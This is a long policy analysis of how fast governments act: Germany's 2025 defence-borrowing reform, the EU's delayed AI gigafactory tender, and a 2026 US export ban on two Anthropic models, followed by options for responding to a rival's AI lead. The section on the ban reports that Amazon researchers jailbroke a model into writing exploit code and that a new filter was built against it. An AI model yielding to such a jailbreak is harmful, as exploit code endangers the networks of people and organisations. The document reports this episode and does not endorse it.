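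The model also explains only part of the delay. For most of 2022 and 2023 the ministry had more money than it could spend, so the budget dispute cannot have delayed its first orders. The dispute did more harm by leaving arms manufacturers unsure how much the ministry would buy after the fund ran out. Wolff and colleagues found that in 2023 parliament's commitments to spend money more than three years ahead were falling. A company is unlikely to build a new factory if its only large customer may run out of money in 2027.

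### Seventeen days in March 2025

Merz had campaigned on keeping the debt limit, and said just after the 23 February election that he did not plan to reform it in the near future. On 4 March he and the Social Democrats, his likely coalition partners, proposed exempting all defence spending above 1% of GDP from the limit and borrowing €500 billion for infrastructure. The Bundestag passed the package on 18 March, and the chamber representing the state governments approved it on 21 March.

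The news from Washington gave Merz a reason to change his mind. On 28 February Trump had quarrelled with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in front of television cameras, and on 3 March the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine. But the seats in the two parliaments explain the hurry better:

| | Outgoing Bundestag | New Bundestag |
|---|---|---|
| Total seats | 733 | 630 |
| Votes needed to amend the constitution | 489 | 420 |
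| Seats of the conservatives, Social Democrats and Greens | 520 | 413 |

In the new Bundestag, the three parties would be seven votes short and would need support from the far-right AfD or from the Left, which opposed rearmament. The old parliament could still pass laws until the new one met, which was due to happen on 25 March, so Merz had three weeks from his announcement to pass an amendment. He might not get another chance for four years.

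This gave the Greens, who would not be in the next government, great bargaining power. They first refused to support the package, then agreed on 14 March in return for €100 billion for climate protection and a wider exemption that also covered civil defence, intelligence services and aid to countries under attack.

The same three parties had held more than two-thirds of the seats for the previous three years, so they could have passed such a reform earlier if they had all wanted to. Before November 2024, the Social Democrats and Greens would have had to break with the Free Democrats to do it. The conservatives did not want to solve a rival government's budget problems, which were helping them in the polls. After the election, the conservatives expected to govern and would soon face the shortage of money themselves. In the model's terms, their cost of waiting rose sharply within days, and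 the deadline raised it further.

In Alesina and Drazen's model, the groups face no deadline, and one of them always ends up paying more. In 2025 the German parties instead agreed to borrow, which passed much of the cost to taxpayers who took no part in the negotiations. This made a deal possible because it left the parties much less to fight over. But the reform is a poor guide for countries that already have large debts. Germany's public debt was only a little over 60% of GDP, and lenders might not let more indebted countries borrow on this scale.

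*Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006), a broader study of many countries, found that governments are more likely to end large deficits or inflation in a crisis, soon after taking office, when they have large majorities, and when the executive faces few constraints. In March 2025 Germany had a crisis and a newly elected parliament, but Scholz was a caretaker chancellor without a majority and Merz had not yet formed a government. The urgency of the crisis seems to have made up for their weak political positions.

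The speed made the decision less democratic, because a parliament that voters had just replaced made one of the largest financial decisions in Germany's postwar history. Most Germans polled that month thought Merz had misled them. The AfD and the Left asked the Constitutional Court to stop the session, but it refused because the old parliament keeps its full powers until the new one meets. Merz's use of the old parliament was legal, but he could have told voters before the election that he might need to borrow. Pistorius had been arguing for it publicly for almost a year.

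### Money and equipment in 2026

The collapse of the coalition continued to cause delay even after the reform. Merz became chancellor in May 2025, but the old government had not passed a budget for that year, so the Bundestag did not approve one until September.

Since then the defence budget has grown quickly. The regular budget rises by about a third in 2027, from roughly €83 billion to €109.7 billion, and the last of the special fund adds almost €30 billion. The total is about three times what Germany spent in 2021. Großwald's *Klingbeil's 2027 Budget* (2026), from a defence newsletter, puts borrowing under the new exemption at €85.4 billion. 包 (2026), in *2027年预算案在德国联邦议院过关 多数民众反对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, expects annual interest payments to reach €41.4 billion and cites a poll in which 59% of respondents opposed the 2027 budget as a whole.

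The ministry cannot spend the money as fast as parliament provides it. It will leave about €14 billion of its 2026 procurement money unspent, nearly twice as much as the year before, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 198 · EUR 14 billion of Bundeswehr procurement money goes unspent* (2026). Großwald's *Rheinmetall Cuts Its 2026 Sales Guidance to EUR 13.2 Billion* (2026) reports that a large order for Boxer armoured vehicles has slipped to 2027 and that some ammunition is late. The F-35 that Pistorius presented in September 2026 was still in a factory in Texas, 51 months after parliament approved the fund that paid for it.

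Germany recognized the threat within three days and made its first decision in about 15 weeks, but permanent funding took 37 months and much of the equipment will take five years or more. Doubling the money in 2022 would probably have achieved little more by the end of 2023, because the ministry was not yet placing enough orders to use what it had.

Rushed procurement can also go wrong when officials keep to old habits. The Bundeswehr is replacing its analogue radios with digital ones, but it kept buying lorries with fittings for the analogue sets until May 2026, according to federal audit office findings reported in Wiegold (2026), *Rechnungshof-Bemerkung zu D-LBO*. The manufacturer had offered fittings for digital radios at the beginning of 2025, but the procurement office declined because it would have had to change the contract and expected to pay more for each lorry. Converting the lorries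 will now cost at least €84,000 each and more than €100 million in total.

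## The European Union's plan for AI gigafactories

In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a €20 billion plan for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training and running AI models. The EU did not invite bids until 30 July 2026, almost 18 months later, and has since postponed the bidding deadline. By early December 2026 no company had a contract to build one. Three German parties changed their country's constitution in 17 days once they all wanted to, but the gigafactories need a budget that 27 governments can accept, matching money from the host countries, and companies willing to pay for most of the construction.

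### What the EU wants to build

Under the original plan, each of five gigafactories would have about 100,000 advanced chips and use one gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Europe already has 19 smaller "AI factories". The most powerful has 25,000 such chips, according to Agence Europe.

The European Commission calls the shortage of large computing centres a major bottleneck that threatens Europe's competitiveness and independence. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. In June 2026, while the Commission was still preparing its call for bids, the United States cut off foreign access to frontier AI, which showed how risky such reliance can be.

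Gigafactories would reduce this dependence only partly, because Europe has no company that makes comparable chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure builders can get enough chips. An American government could not easily switch off a computing centre in Spain or Poland, but it could block sales of the next generation of chips.

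Companies would build and run the centres. The EU and national governments would support them by buying computing time in advance through EuroHPC, a joint body that already buys Europe's public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public buyers as an "anchor customer". This guaranteed demand should make it easier for builders to borrow the rest of the money they need. Researchers, public authorities and small companies would have access to the computing time.

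### Eighteen months to a call for bids

| Step | Date | Months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Commission announces the plan | February 2025 | 0 |
| Companies finish registering interest | 20 June 2025 | 4 |
| EU governments approve the legal change | 9 December 2025 | 10 |
| Legal change adopted | 16 January 2026 | 11 |
| EuroHPC opens the call for bids | 30 July 2026 | 18 |
| Original deadline for bids | 12 November 2026 | 21 |
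| Current deadline for larger sites | 30 December 2026 | 23 |
| Current deadline for smaller sites | 4 February 2027 | 24 |
| First centres open | Mid-2028 at the earliest | 41 or more |

The plan started well. By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest (77 by its later count), covering 60 sites in 16 countries. Together the respondents expected to buy at least three million processors. According to the Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025), the formal call was due in the fourth quarter of that year.

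The Commission later aimed for May 2026, and then for July. The policy researcher Maria Nowicka said of the delays, "I think I've lost count," in The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. Six weeks before the call opened, EuroHPC JU warned bidders in the slides of its *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the terms were still preliminary and had no legal force.

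No bids had arrived by 22 October, when the EU moved the November deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit large bids in the last few days, so this alone was not alarming. But on 5 November EuroHPC JU (2026) gave bidders for the smaller sites until February 2027. At the end of the month it gave bidders for the larger sites until 30 December to finish their proposals, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

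At least one bidding group has since shrunk. On 4 December, *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026) cited a newspaper report that the telecoms company Vodafone and the web host Ionos had left a group led by the German builder Hochtief.

The Commission still expects to choose the winners early in 2027. They would have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to start operating. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives a target of mid-2028, which fits that schedule only if the winners sign almost immediately. Bidders for the smaller sites can hardly sign that soon, since their bids are due in February.

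The EU will need at least 23 months to get from announcing its AI gigafactories to signing a contract, and then plans to build them in 18 months. By contrast, the United States took only weeks to decide to expand its navy in 1940, but years to build the ships. For the EU, a faster decision would therefore help more than faster construction. The Commission was also slow to announce the plan, taking 26 months if one counts from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

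### A budget that ends in 2027

The EU sets limits on its spending for seven years at a time. The current budget runs from 2021 to 2027, and governments had divided up most of it well before 2025. Any member government can veto a new seven-year budget, which also needs the European Parliament's consent. The current one took 31 months to settle, from the Commission's proposal in May 2018 to its adoption in December 2020, two weeks before the budget began.

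EuroHPC therefore split its offer into two phases and left most of the money to the next budget, which starts in 2028:

| | Smaller sites (up to four) | Larger sites (up to three) | EU total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money per site, second phase | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Processors per site, first phase | At least 25,000 | Up to 50,000 | |
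| Processors per site, second phase | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 | |

These are maximum sums. Member states have to match them, which brings public funding to €10 billion. The Commission hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion, for a total of €30 billion.

The first phase explains why Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, counted only about €1 billion as committed. The other 80% of the EU's contribution depends on a future budget, and on 26 November 2026 national leaders were still "light years away" from agreeing on it, according to *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal* (The Irish Times, 2026). The Commission proposed that budget in July 2025. If the talks take as long as they did for the previous budget, they will end in February 2028, a month after the new budget was due to start.

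This makes bidding risky. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a Commission estimate that a gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion. The builder of a larger site could count on at most €400 million of public money in the first phase, or 8 to 10% of the cost, with half coming from the EU and half from the host country. Another €1.6 billion might follow in the second phase. If governments cut the next budget, the builder could lose its most important customer and be left with a half-finished centre.

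### The law and the national budgets

EuroHPC's founding law covered supercomputers and AI factories but not gigafactories, so governments had to amend it before the Commission could open the call. They approved the amendment in December 2025, with rules on financing and protections for start-ups, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council gives go-ahead for first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’*. The Commission therefore could not have opened the call in 2025 as planned, but the need for an amendment does not account for the six months it took after January.

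National governments must also fund their share. Under EuroHPC JU guidance on the amended law, a country must commit its money before the call opens. A country whose parliament has not yet passed the budget can make a provisional commitment and confirm it six weeks before bids are due. Under the earlier deadline of 12 November, firm commitments would have been due by 1 October, when many parliaments are only beginning to debate the following year's budget. The new deadline of 4 February would move that date to 24 December. EuroHPC gave unfinished national budgets as its reason for the extension.

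The Council of the EU (2025), where the governments meet, had also set out how countries could spend leftover pandemic recovery money on gigafactories. But that money had a deadline of August 2026, and EuroHPC opened its call on 30 July. By then, eighteen countries, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, had agreed to buy computing time together.

### Seven sites in at least seven countries

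Each country would like its own gigafactory. The plan grew from five sites to as many as seven, and EuroHPC expects them to span at least seven countries. In August the Spanish minister Óscar López said he was "absolutely convinced" that Spain would win one of the first, according to Europa Press' *López confía en que España acoja una de las tres primeras gigafactorías* (2026). Spain's bid brings together the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the builder ACS, the telecoms company Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.

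Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, the best-known European developer of AI models, called planning at a national level "completely stupid" and wants one much larger European effort. Mensch has an interest in this, because Mistral would be an obvious user of such a centre, but his technical point is sound. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips working closely together, so seven medium-sized centres are less useful for training than one centre with the same total number of chips. Seven sites would do almost as well for running finished models, which takes far less coordination. Several centres are politically easier, however, since a government is unlikely to match EU money for a centre in another country.

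Companies also disagree about who should own the centres. In March 2026 the European AI Forum, an association of more than 3,000 AI companies, wrote to EuroHPC and the Commission about protecting European control (*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, 2026). The final call admits companies from the United States, Britain, Japan and India, among others. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) presents this as a way to attract capital. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict because European investors alone may not raise €20 billion, and a centre with a large American owner would be more exposed to orders from the US government.

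It is also unclear who would use so much computing power. Tim Höttges, the head of Deutsche Telekom, said his company would take part only if industry and government customers guaranteed demand. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that in November Höttges still expected too little use under the terms of the tender.

### What private companies built meanwhile

Deutsche Telekom built an AI computing centre in Munich with Nvidia without waiting for the EU or using state money. It announced the centre in June 2025, the month the Commission counted its 76 expressions of interest, and opened it in February 2026. By November the centre was full, with customers such as Siemens and Daimler Truck, and the company was spending almost €250 million more to double the number of chips, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung.

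The Munich centre is small and will use only 20 megawatts even after the expansion, but companies have built large centres quickly too. The American company xAI says it installed 100,000 processors in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. The EU requires the same number of a larger gigafactory after its second phase. xAI saved time by using an empty factory and running gas turbines for months without air permits, so European companies could not simply do the same.

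Private investment is also larger. The Japanese company SoftBank has announced up to €75 billion for data centres in France alone, two and a half times the expected total for all seven gigafactories. SoftBank may spend less, but the EU may also raise less private money than it hopes.

The Commission has lost bidders because of its delays. About 70 companies had shown interest, but by June 2026 only around 10 groups still expected to bid. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, lost enthusiasm because of the long and complex procedure and is building its own data centre south of Berlin.

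AI changed a good deal in the 18 months between the announcement and the call. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If so, the company made about 28 months of progress at the old pace in those 18 months, and if the faster pace continues, it will have made more than six years of such progress by mid-2028. If the computing power used in the largest training runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, it was about nine times as great in July 2026 as in February 2025. The EU now asks for 25,000 to 50,000 chips per site in the first phase, down from the 100,000 it first had in mind, though newer chips will make up part of the difference.

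In the fast case, rivals have 26 months from October 2025 to respond, which gives them until December 2027. Builders would be at most a year into construction by then.

### The Dublin meeting

EU leaders held their first detailed discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, 21 months after the Commission announced the gigafactories and one day after the original deadline for bids. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had written that such a discussion "is now needed" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who often warns of AI's dangers, were due to brief them.

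The leaders called for more investment and closer cooperation. Costa wanted Europe to adopt AI faster and depend less on others, and French President Emmanuel Macron asked for quicker decisions. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the July figure of €30 billion for gigafactories. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), she thought Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological independence. She promised a financing proposal for the next meeting.

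The most definite result of the day was a team to represent Europe in peace talks over Ukraine. Costa said that the EU would return to AI in February 2027 and discuss its effects on society at a social summit later that year. He expected the next seven-year budget, including a proposed European Competitiveness Fund, to play a decisive role in paying for AI. The leaders agreed that AI was urgent but left funding to the budget talks that were already delaying the gigafactories.

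### Reasons to go slowly

EU law restricts subsidies that favour one company over its competitors. Without such rules, the richest governments could outbid the rest and give public money to companies with good political connections. An open tender with published criteria takes longer than choosing a national champion directly, but it gives other bidders a fair chance and lets auditors check how officials chose the winner. A few months of scrutiny is reasonable when up to €10 billion of taxpayers' money is at stake.

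Bidders spent months waiting for criteria that the Commission kept postponing, and officials waited for money, so much of the delay had little to do with scrutiny. The loss of so many bidders also weakened the competition that the tender was supposed to create.

Europe may also be right not to build on the American scale. The EU's Chips Act of 2022 aimed to double Europe's share of world chip production by 2030 but has failed to raise it, so a large public target does not guarantee results. AI chips also age quickly, and a centre that bought all its chips in 2025 would have three-year-old ones by 2028. The two phases let the EU stop after the first if there are too few customers.

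Fast construction can also reduce public support. Germany's economics minister, Katherina Reiche, pointed to the United States, where data centres became a major issue in the 2026 midterm elections and many towns halted or restricted them after residents protested about their use of electricity and water. European governments could lose years if they approved large sites in a hurry and voters then opposed them.

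The doubts about demand are harder to judge. Deutsche Telekom's Munich centre filled up within nine months, so German companies will evidently pay for computing power in Europe. Neither Höttges nor the Commission can know whether they would fill a centre fifty times as large, and a smaller first phase is a sensible way to find out. That phase could have started in 2026 if the Commission had kept to its first timetable, since it needed only about €1 billion from the existing EU budget.

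## Allied governments and the American cut-off of frontier AI in 2026

The American government cut off foreign access to two of the world's most capable AI models seven weeks before the EU invited bids for its gigafactories. Anthropic received the order on the afternoon of 12 June 2026 and disabled both models for everyone that night. The controls lasted 18 days. Allied governments objected almost at once, but their objections did not restore access, and most of what they have proposed since has no funding or legislation to support it.

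### From a limited preview to a ban

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own systems first. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for the government, was one of the few foreign bodies to receive it. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

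Most allies waited longer for access. Anthropic offered it to the EU in early June, after weeks of negotiation, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an article from the British think tank Chatham House.

The US government seemed to want only light regulation at the time. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to submit their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taking part was voluntary, and he explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. On 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners.

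At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone outside the United States, or to any foreign national inside it, including its own employees. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted that critics thought this was licensing after all. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for Americans as well. Its older models stayed available.

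### Washington's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger in any detail. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. The government had already asked Anthropic to pause the launch, without success. It now wanted the models locked down until it had strengthened its own defences, which the official thought might take a few weeks.

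The other company was Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic answered that this was a narrow problem, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. It then gave the task to eight other models, most of them older or weaker. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but if it is right, foreign attackers could already do what worried Washington, and the ban mainly kept the models from people trying to defend their networks.

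Some observers suspected other motives. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5*, from the research institute cep, mentions an unconfirmed report that a group with links to the Chinese government had gained access to Mythos 5. A third possibility is that officials wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because these were available. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) calls this plausible, and it fits well with the failed request for a pause.

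### Eighteen days of allied diplomacy

| Date in June | Washington and Anthropic | Allied governments |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models | |
| 13–14 | | Britain asks for an exemption; European Commission objects to discrimination |
| 15 | Anthropic meets Commerce Department officials | French advisory council publishes proposals |
| 17 | Trump and Anthropic's chief executive attend the G7 lunch | Leaders discuss common standards |
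| By 25 | | EU officials hold talks with the White House |
| 26 | Commerce Department lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again | |
| 30 | Commerce Department lifts the controls | |

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded on the Sunday, two days after the order. He accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", and he announced no countermeasure (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The timing was awkward for Brussels, which was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and minerals (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*).

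Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain from the ban. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* quoted a source close to Trump as saying there was "zero chance" of that. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials had suggested they would relax the controls for everyone or for no one. Britain's close military and intelligence ties with the United States evidently did little to help its case. The government had set up a £500 million fund for British AI companies before the ban.

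French politicians used the strongest language. Gabriel Attal, a presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Macron called for European alternatives while pressing for wider access to Mythos. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* treats this as a sign of how dependent Europe still was. France's domestic intelligence agency did shift some spending to a French supplier, choosing ChapsVision over the American software company Palantir. But an agency can hardly change suppliers within days, so that decision was probably under way before June.

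Bernhard Rohleder, who heads the German digital industry association Bitkom, told DW that Europe must develop powerful AI of its own. The German government seemed to agree. Its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had announced plans toward that goal, but none could replace an American model that month.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, were meeting that week at Evian in France. On 17 June they had lunch with 11 technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. This was the allies' best chance to confront Trump about the ban, but they mostly didn't take it. Mensch, the head of Mistral, said afterwards that the ban "wasn't addressed head-on", according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). The leaders talked instead about keeping advanced AI out of Chinese hands and setting common standards for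 testing it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, did warn about relying on a single supplier, comparing the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis.

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, thinks the summit's digital commitments were fewer than usual but substantial enough to make up for it. The leaders agreed to share data, carry out impartial evaluations and develop common ways of assessing models. There were also reports of an American-led "trusted partner" programme for access. These steps are useful, but a government that knows how to test models still needs someone to give it access to them. Mensch also warned that American companies could entrench themselves abroad by writing and enforcing the standards.

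EU officials had taken their case to the White House by 25 June, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). None of the known allied responses in those 18 days changed a law, committed new money or restored anyone's access.

### How access came back

Over the same two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week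 government standoff*).

The firmest promises to come out of the dispute were those Anthropic made to Washington. It offered American officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises are voluntary but more specific than anything the allies obtained.

Foreign Glasswing partners had to keep waiting for Mythos 5. The Next Web had listed ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations that lost access in June, but on 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, about three months after the original offer. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not receive.

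In the days before NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, European allies were asking for access to the most capable models while developing military AI of their own. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected them to argue about this in the corridors, because it barely featured on the official agenda. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, said that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that the alliance had to adapt. Allies that wanted American help against Russia and now wanted American AI too had good reason not to provoke Trump in public.

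### Proposals and commitments by December

Several writers argued that the best answer was cooperation among middle powers, states with real resources but no leading frontier AI industry, such as Britain, France, Germany, Japan or India. Chatham House suggested building on the United Nations dialogue on AI in July. AI Frontiers proposed that these countries align their testing and incident monitoring, buy AI together and invest in each other's companies. Its more ambitious model was the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that four European countries developed jointly. This precedent is discouraging if states need to act quickly, because the four countries founded the joint company in 1986 and received the first production aircraft in 2003.

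In September Macron took up a similar idea at the United Nations, calling for a "coalition of the independents" that would pool computing power and build a shared frontier model for anyone to use. Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. Joining the leading country is quicker than balancing against it, as Macron proposed, but Washington could still change its mind.

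Discussion was also turning to the danger of losing control of AI. AI companies were by then calling for a slowdown, and on 23 September Altman, Amodei and other experts addressed the UN Security Council. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" because it might move too fast for people to intervene. Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Later that week, he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for serious AI security incidents (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). The middle powers had no part in this agreement, which was a more practical result than the speeches in New York.

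British politicians disagreed over how far to restrict AI. In September more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Burnham to support MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He wants an agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. The AI Security Institute had warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

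An agreement to keep AI under control could help everyone, but it would not necessarily give Britain or France more access to AI. Such an agreement also depends on the countries that lead in AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain would need the support of both the United States and China. A ban in Britain alone would not bind the companies closest to building superintelligence.

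| Response | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Call for bids open, no construction contract |
| British fund for domestic AI companies | £500 million, set up before the ban |
| ENISA access to Mythos | Testing an older version since September |
| G7 standards for testing models | Political agreement |
| US–UK AI defence partnership | Announced in September |
| Macron's shared frontier model | Proposal |
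| G20 agreement on human control | British aim for 2027 |
| British ban on superintelligence | Government opposed |

None of the new proposals, except possibly the defence partnership, had bound a government to spend money or share a model. The main funding predated these proposals. Bitter writes of hundreds of billions of dollars going into technological independence, but one of his examples, the EU's InvestAI programme, dates from February 2025, and another, France's PROQCIMA, is for quantum computers. The EU's AI law requires companies to test their most capable models and inform regulators, but not to offer those models in Europe.

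### One letter against many budgets

Lutnick could act in an afternoon because Congress had already given his department the power, or something close to it. The government never published the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the order's most likely basis was a 2018 export control law. Under that law, the department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for any activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but never one that covered all foreigners. By contrast, Congress had to pass the McMahon Act to stop nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946.

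Export lawyers doubted that the power covers a model used over the internet, since nothing physically leaves the country. Anthropic still complied before contesting the order, because it faced penalties if it disobeyed.

The American government therefore took three days from the launch to decide, and the company carried out the decision within a few hours. Nobody had to find money, build anything or persuade a parliament. A government that wants to replace the models has to do all three, and also needs chips, electricity and researchers who could earn more in California. Even sums that sound large at home are small in this industry. Britain's £500 million would cover roughly two weeks of the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI for computing power. Money alone may not be enough. AI Frontiers points out that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's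 entire defence budget, and still had weaker models than OpenAI and Anthropic.

A ban can also make it harder to build a replacement. One way to catch up is distillation, in which developers train a new model on the answers of a better one. *Dependence Day?*, a note the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the order, says Chinese companies almost certainly closed much of the gap with American ones this way. Fable 5 already slowed down when it detected such attempts. A ban rules out distillation altogether, and foreign developers also lose a tool that might have helped them write code and run experiments. Meanwhile the leader can keep working, since, as Chatham House notes, blocking a finished model does not slow the development of the next.

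A ban eventually harms the country that imposes it. Trump wanted allies to build on American technology, and Brookings argued that refusing them the best models undercut that aim. Foreign customers who fear another shutdown may choose a weaker but more reliable supplier. But switching takes months or years, and until then the ban does the American government little harm. Allies could respond faster by withholding supplies that American companies need, though that would put their own access to American AI at greater risk.

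### How much a short ban proves

The ban can also look like a blunder that Washington soon corrected. AI Frontiers predicted on 19 June that access would return, partly because the order also applied to foreign researchers inside American laboratories, whose work the companies could not do without. Access returned within two weeks. Most European businesses did not need the best model, and they could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about as capable as Fable 5. The Next Web reported that British hospitals and banks had built Fable 5 into their work, but it had been public for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it.

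Americans had strong reasons to want the controls lifted too. DW reported that more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the ban deprived defenders of their best tools while China caught up. On this view, the episode is weak evidence about whether an American lead would last. The order did not improve American models or weaken foreign ones, and a government that has to back down after 18 days does not fully control its own companies' technology.

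That is a fair reading of the damage done in June, which was small, but a less convincing reason to expect the next ban to be short. Washington refused Britain's request and restored access to American organisations first, so allied pressure seems to have had little to do with the reversal. The effective pressure came from American users and companies, and it was strong because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If AI companies learn to check nationality reliably, a future government could shut out foreigners without inconveniencing many Americans.

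The alternatives were also less secure than they seemed. In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. American organisations did receive it, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by The Next Web. Anthropic did not need a government order to withhold the model, and it has not explained why it did so. This may have been a single decision and not a policy, since the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

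Whether 18 days is a short time depends on how fast AI is improving. If the pace has doubled, as METR estimates, Anthropic makes as much progress in 18 days as it used to make in about 36. At ten times the old pace, it would make six months' worth.

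## What governments could do within months

If a rival's AI lead were growing fast, governments could issue orders immediately, but they would have to rely on the legal powers, money and equipment they already had. New chip plants and frontier laboratories would do more to restore the balance, but they take years to build. The most discussed faster options are withholding supplies from the leader, threatening to sabotage its AI projects, persuading it to limit itself, and agreeing on inspections.

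### The fastest responses

| Time needed | Response | Who has to agree | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Order under existing law, such as an export ban | One minister or the head of government | Other countries can retaliate |
| Days to weeks | Emergency diplomacy | Head of government | May produce only promises |
| Days to weeks | Higher military alert | Head of government | A rival may expect an attack |
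| Months | Emergency fund | Legislature | There may be little to buy |
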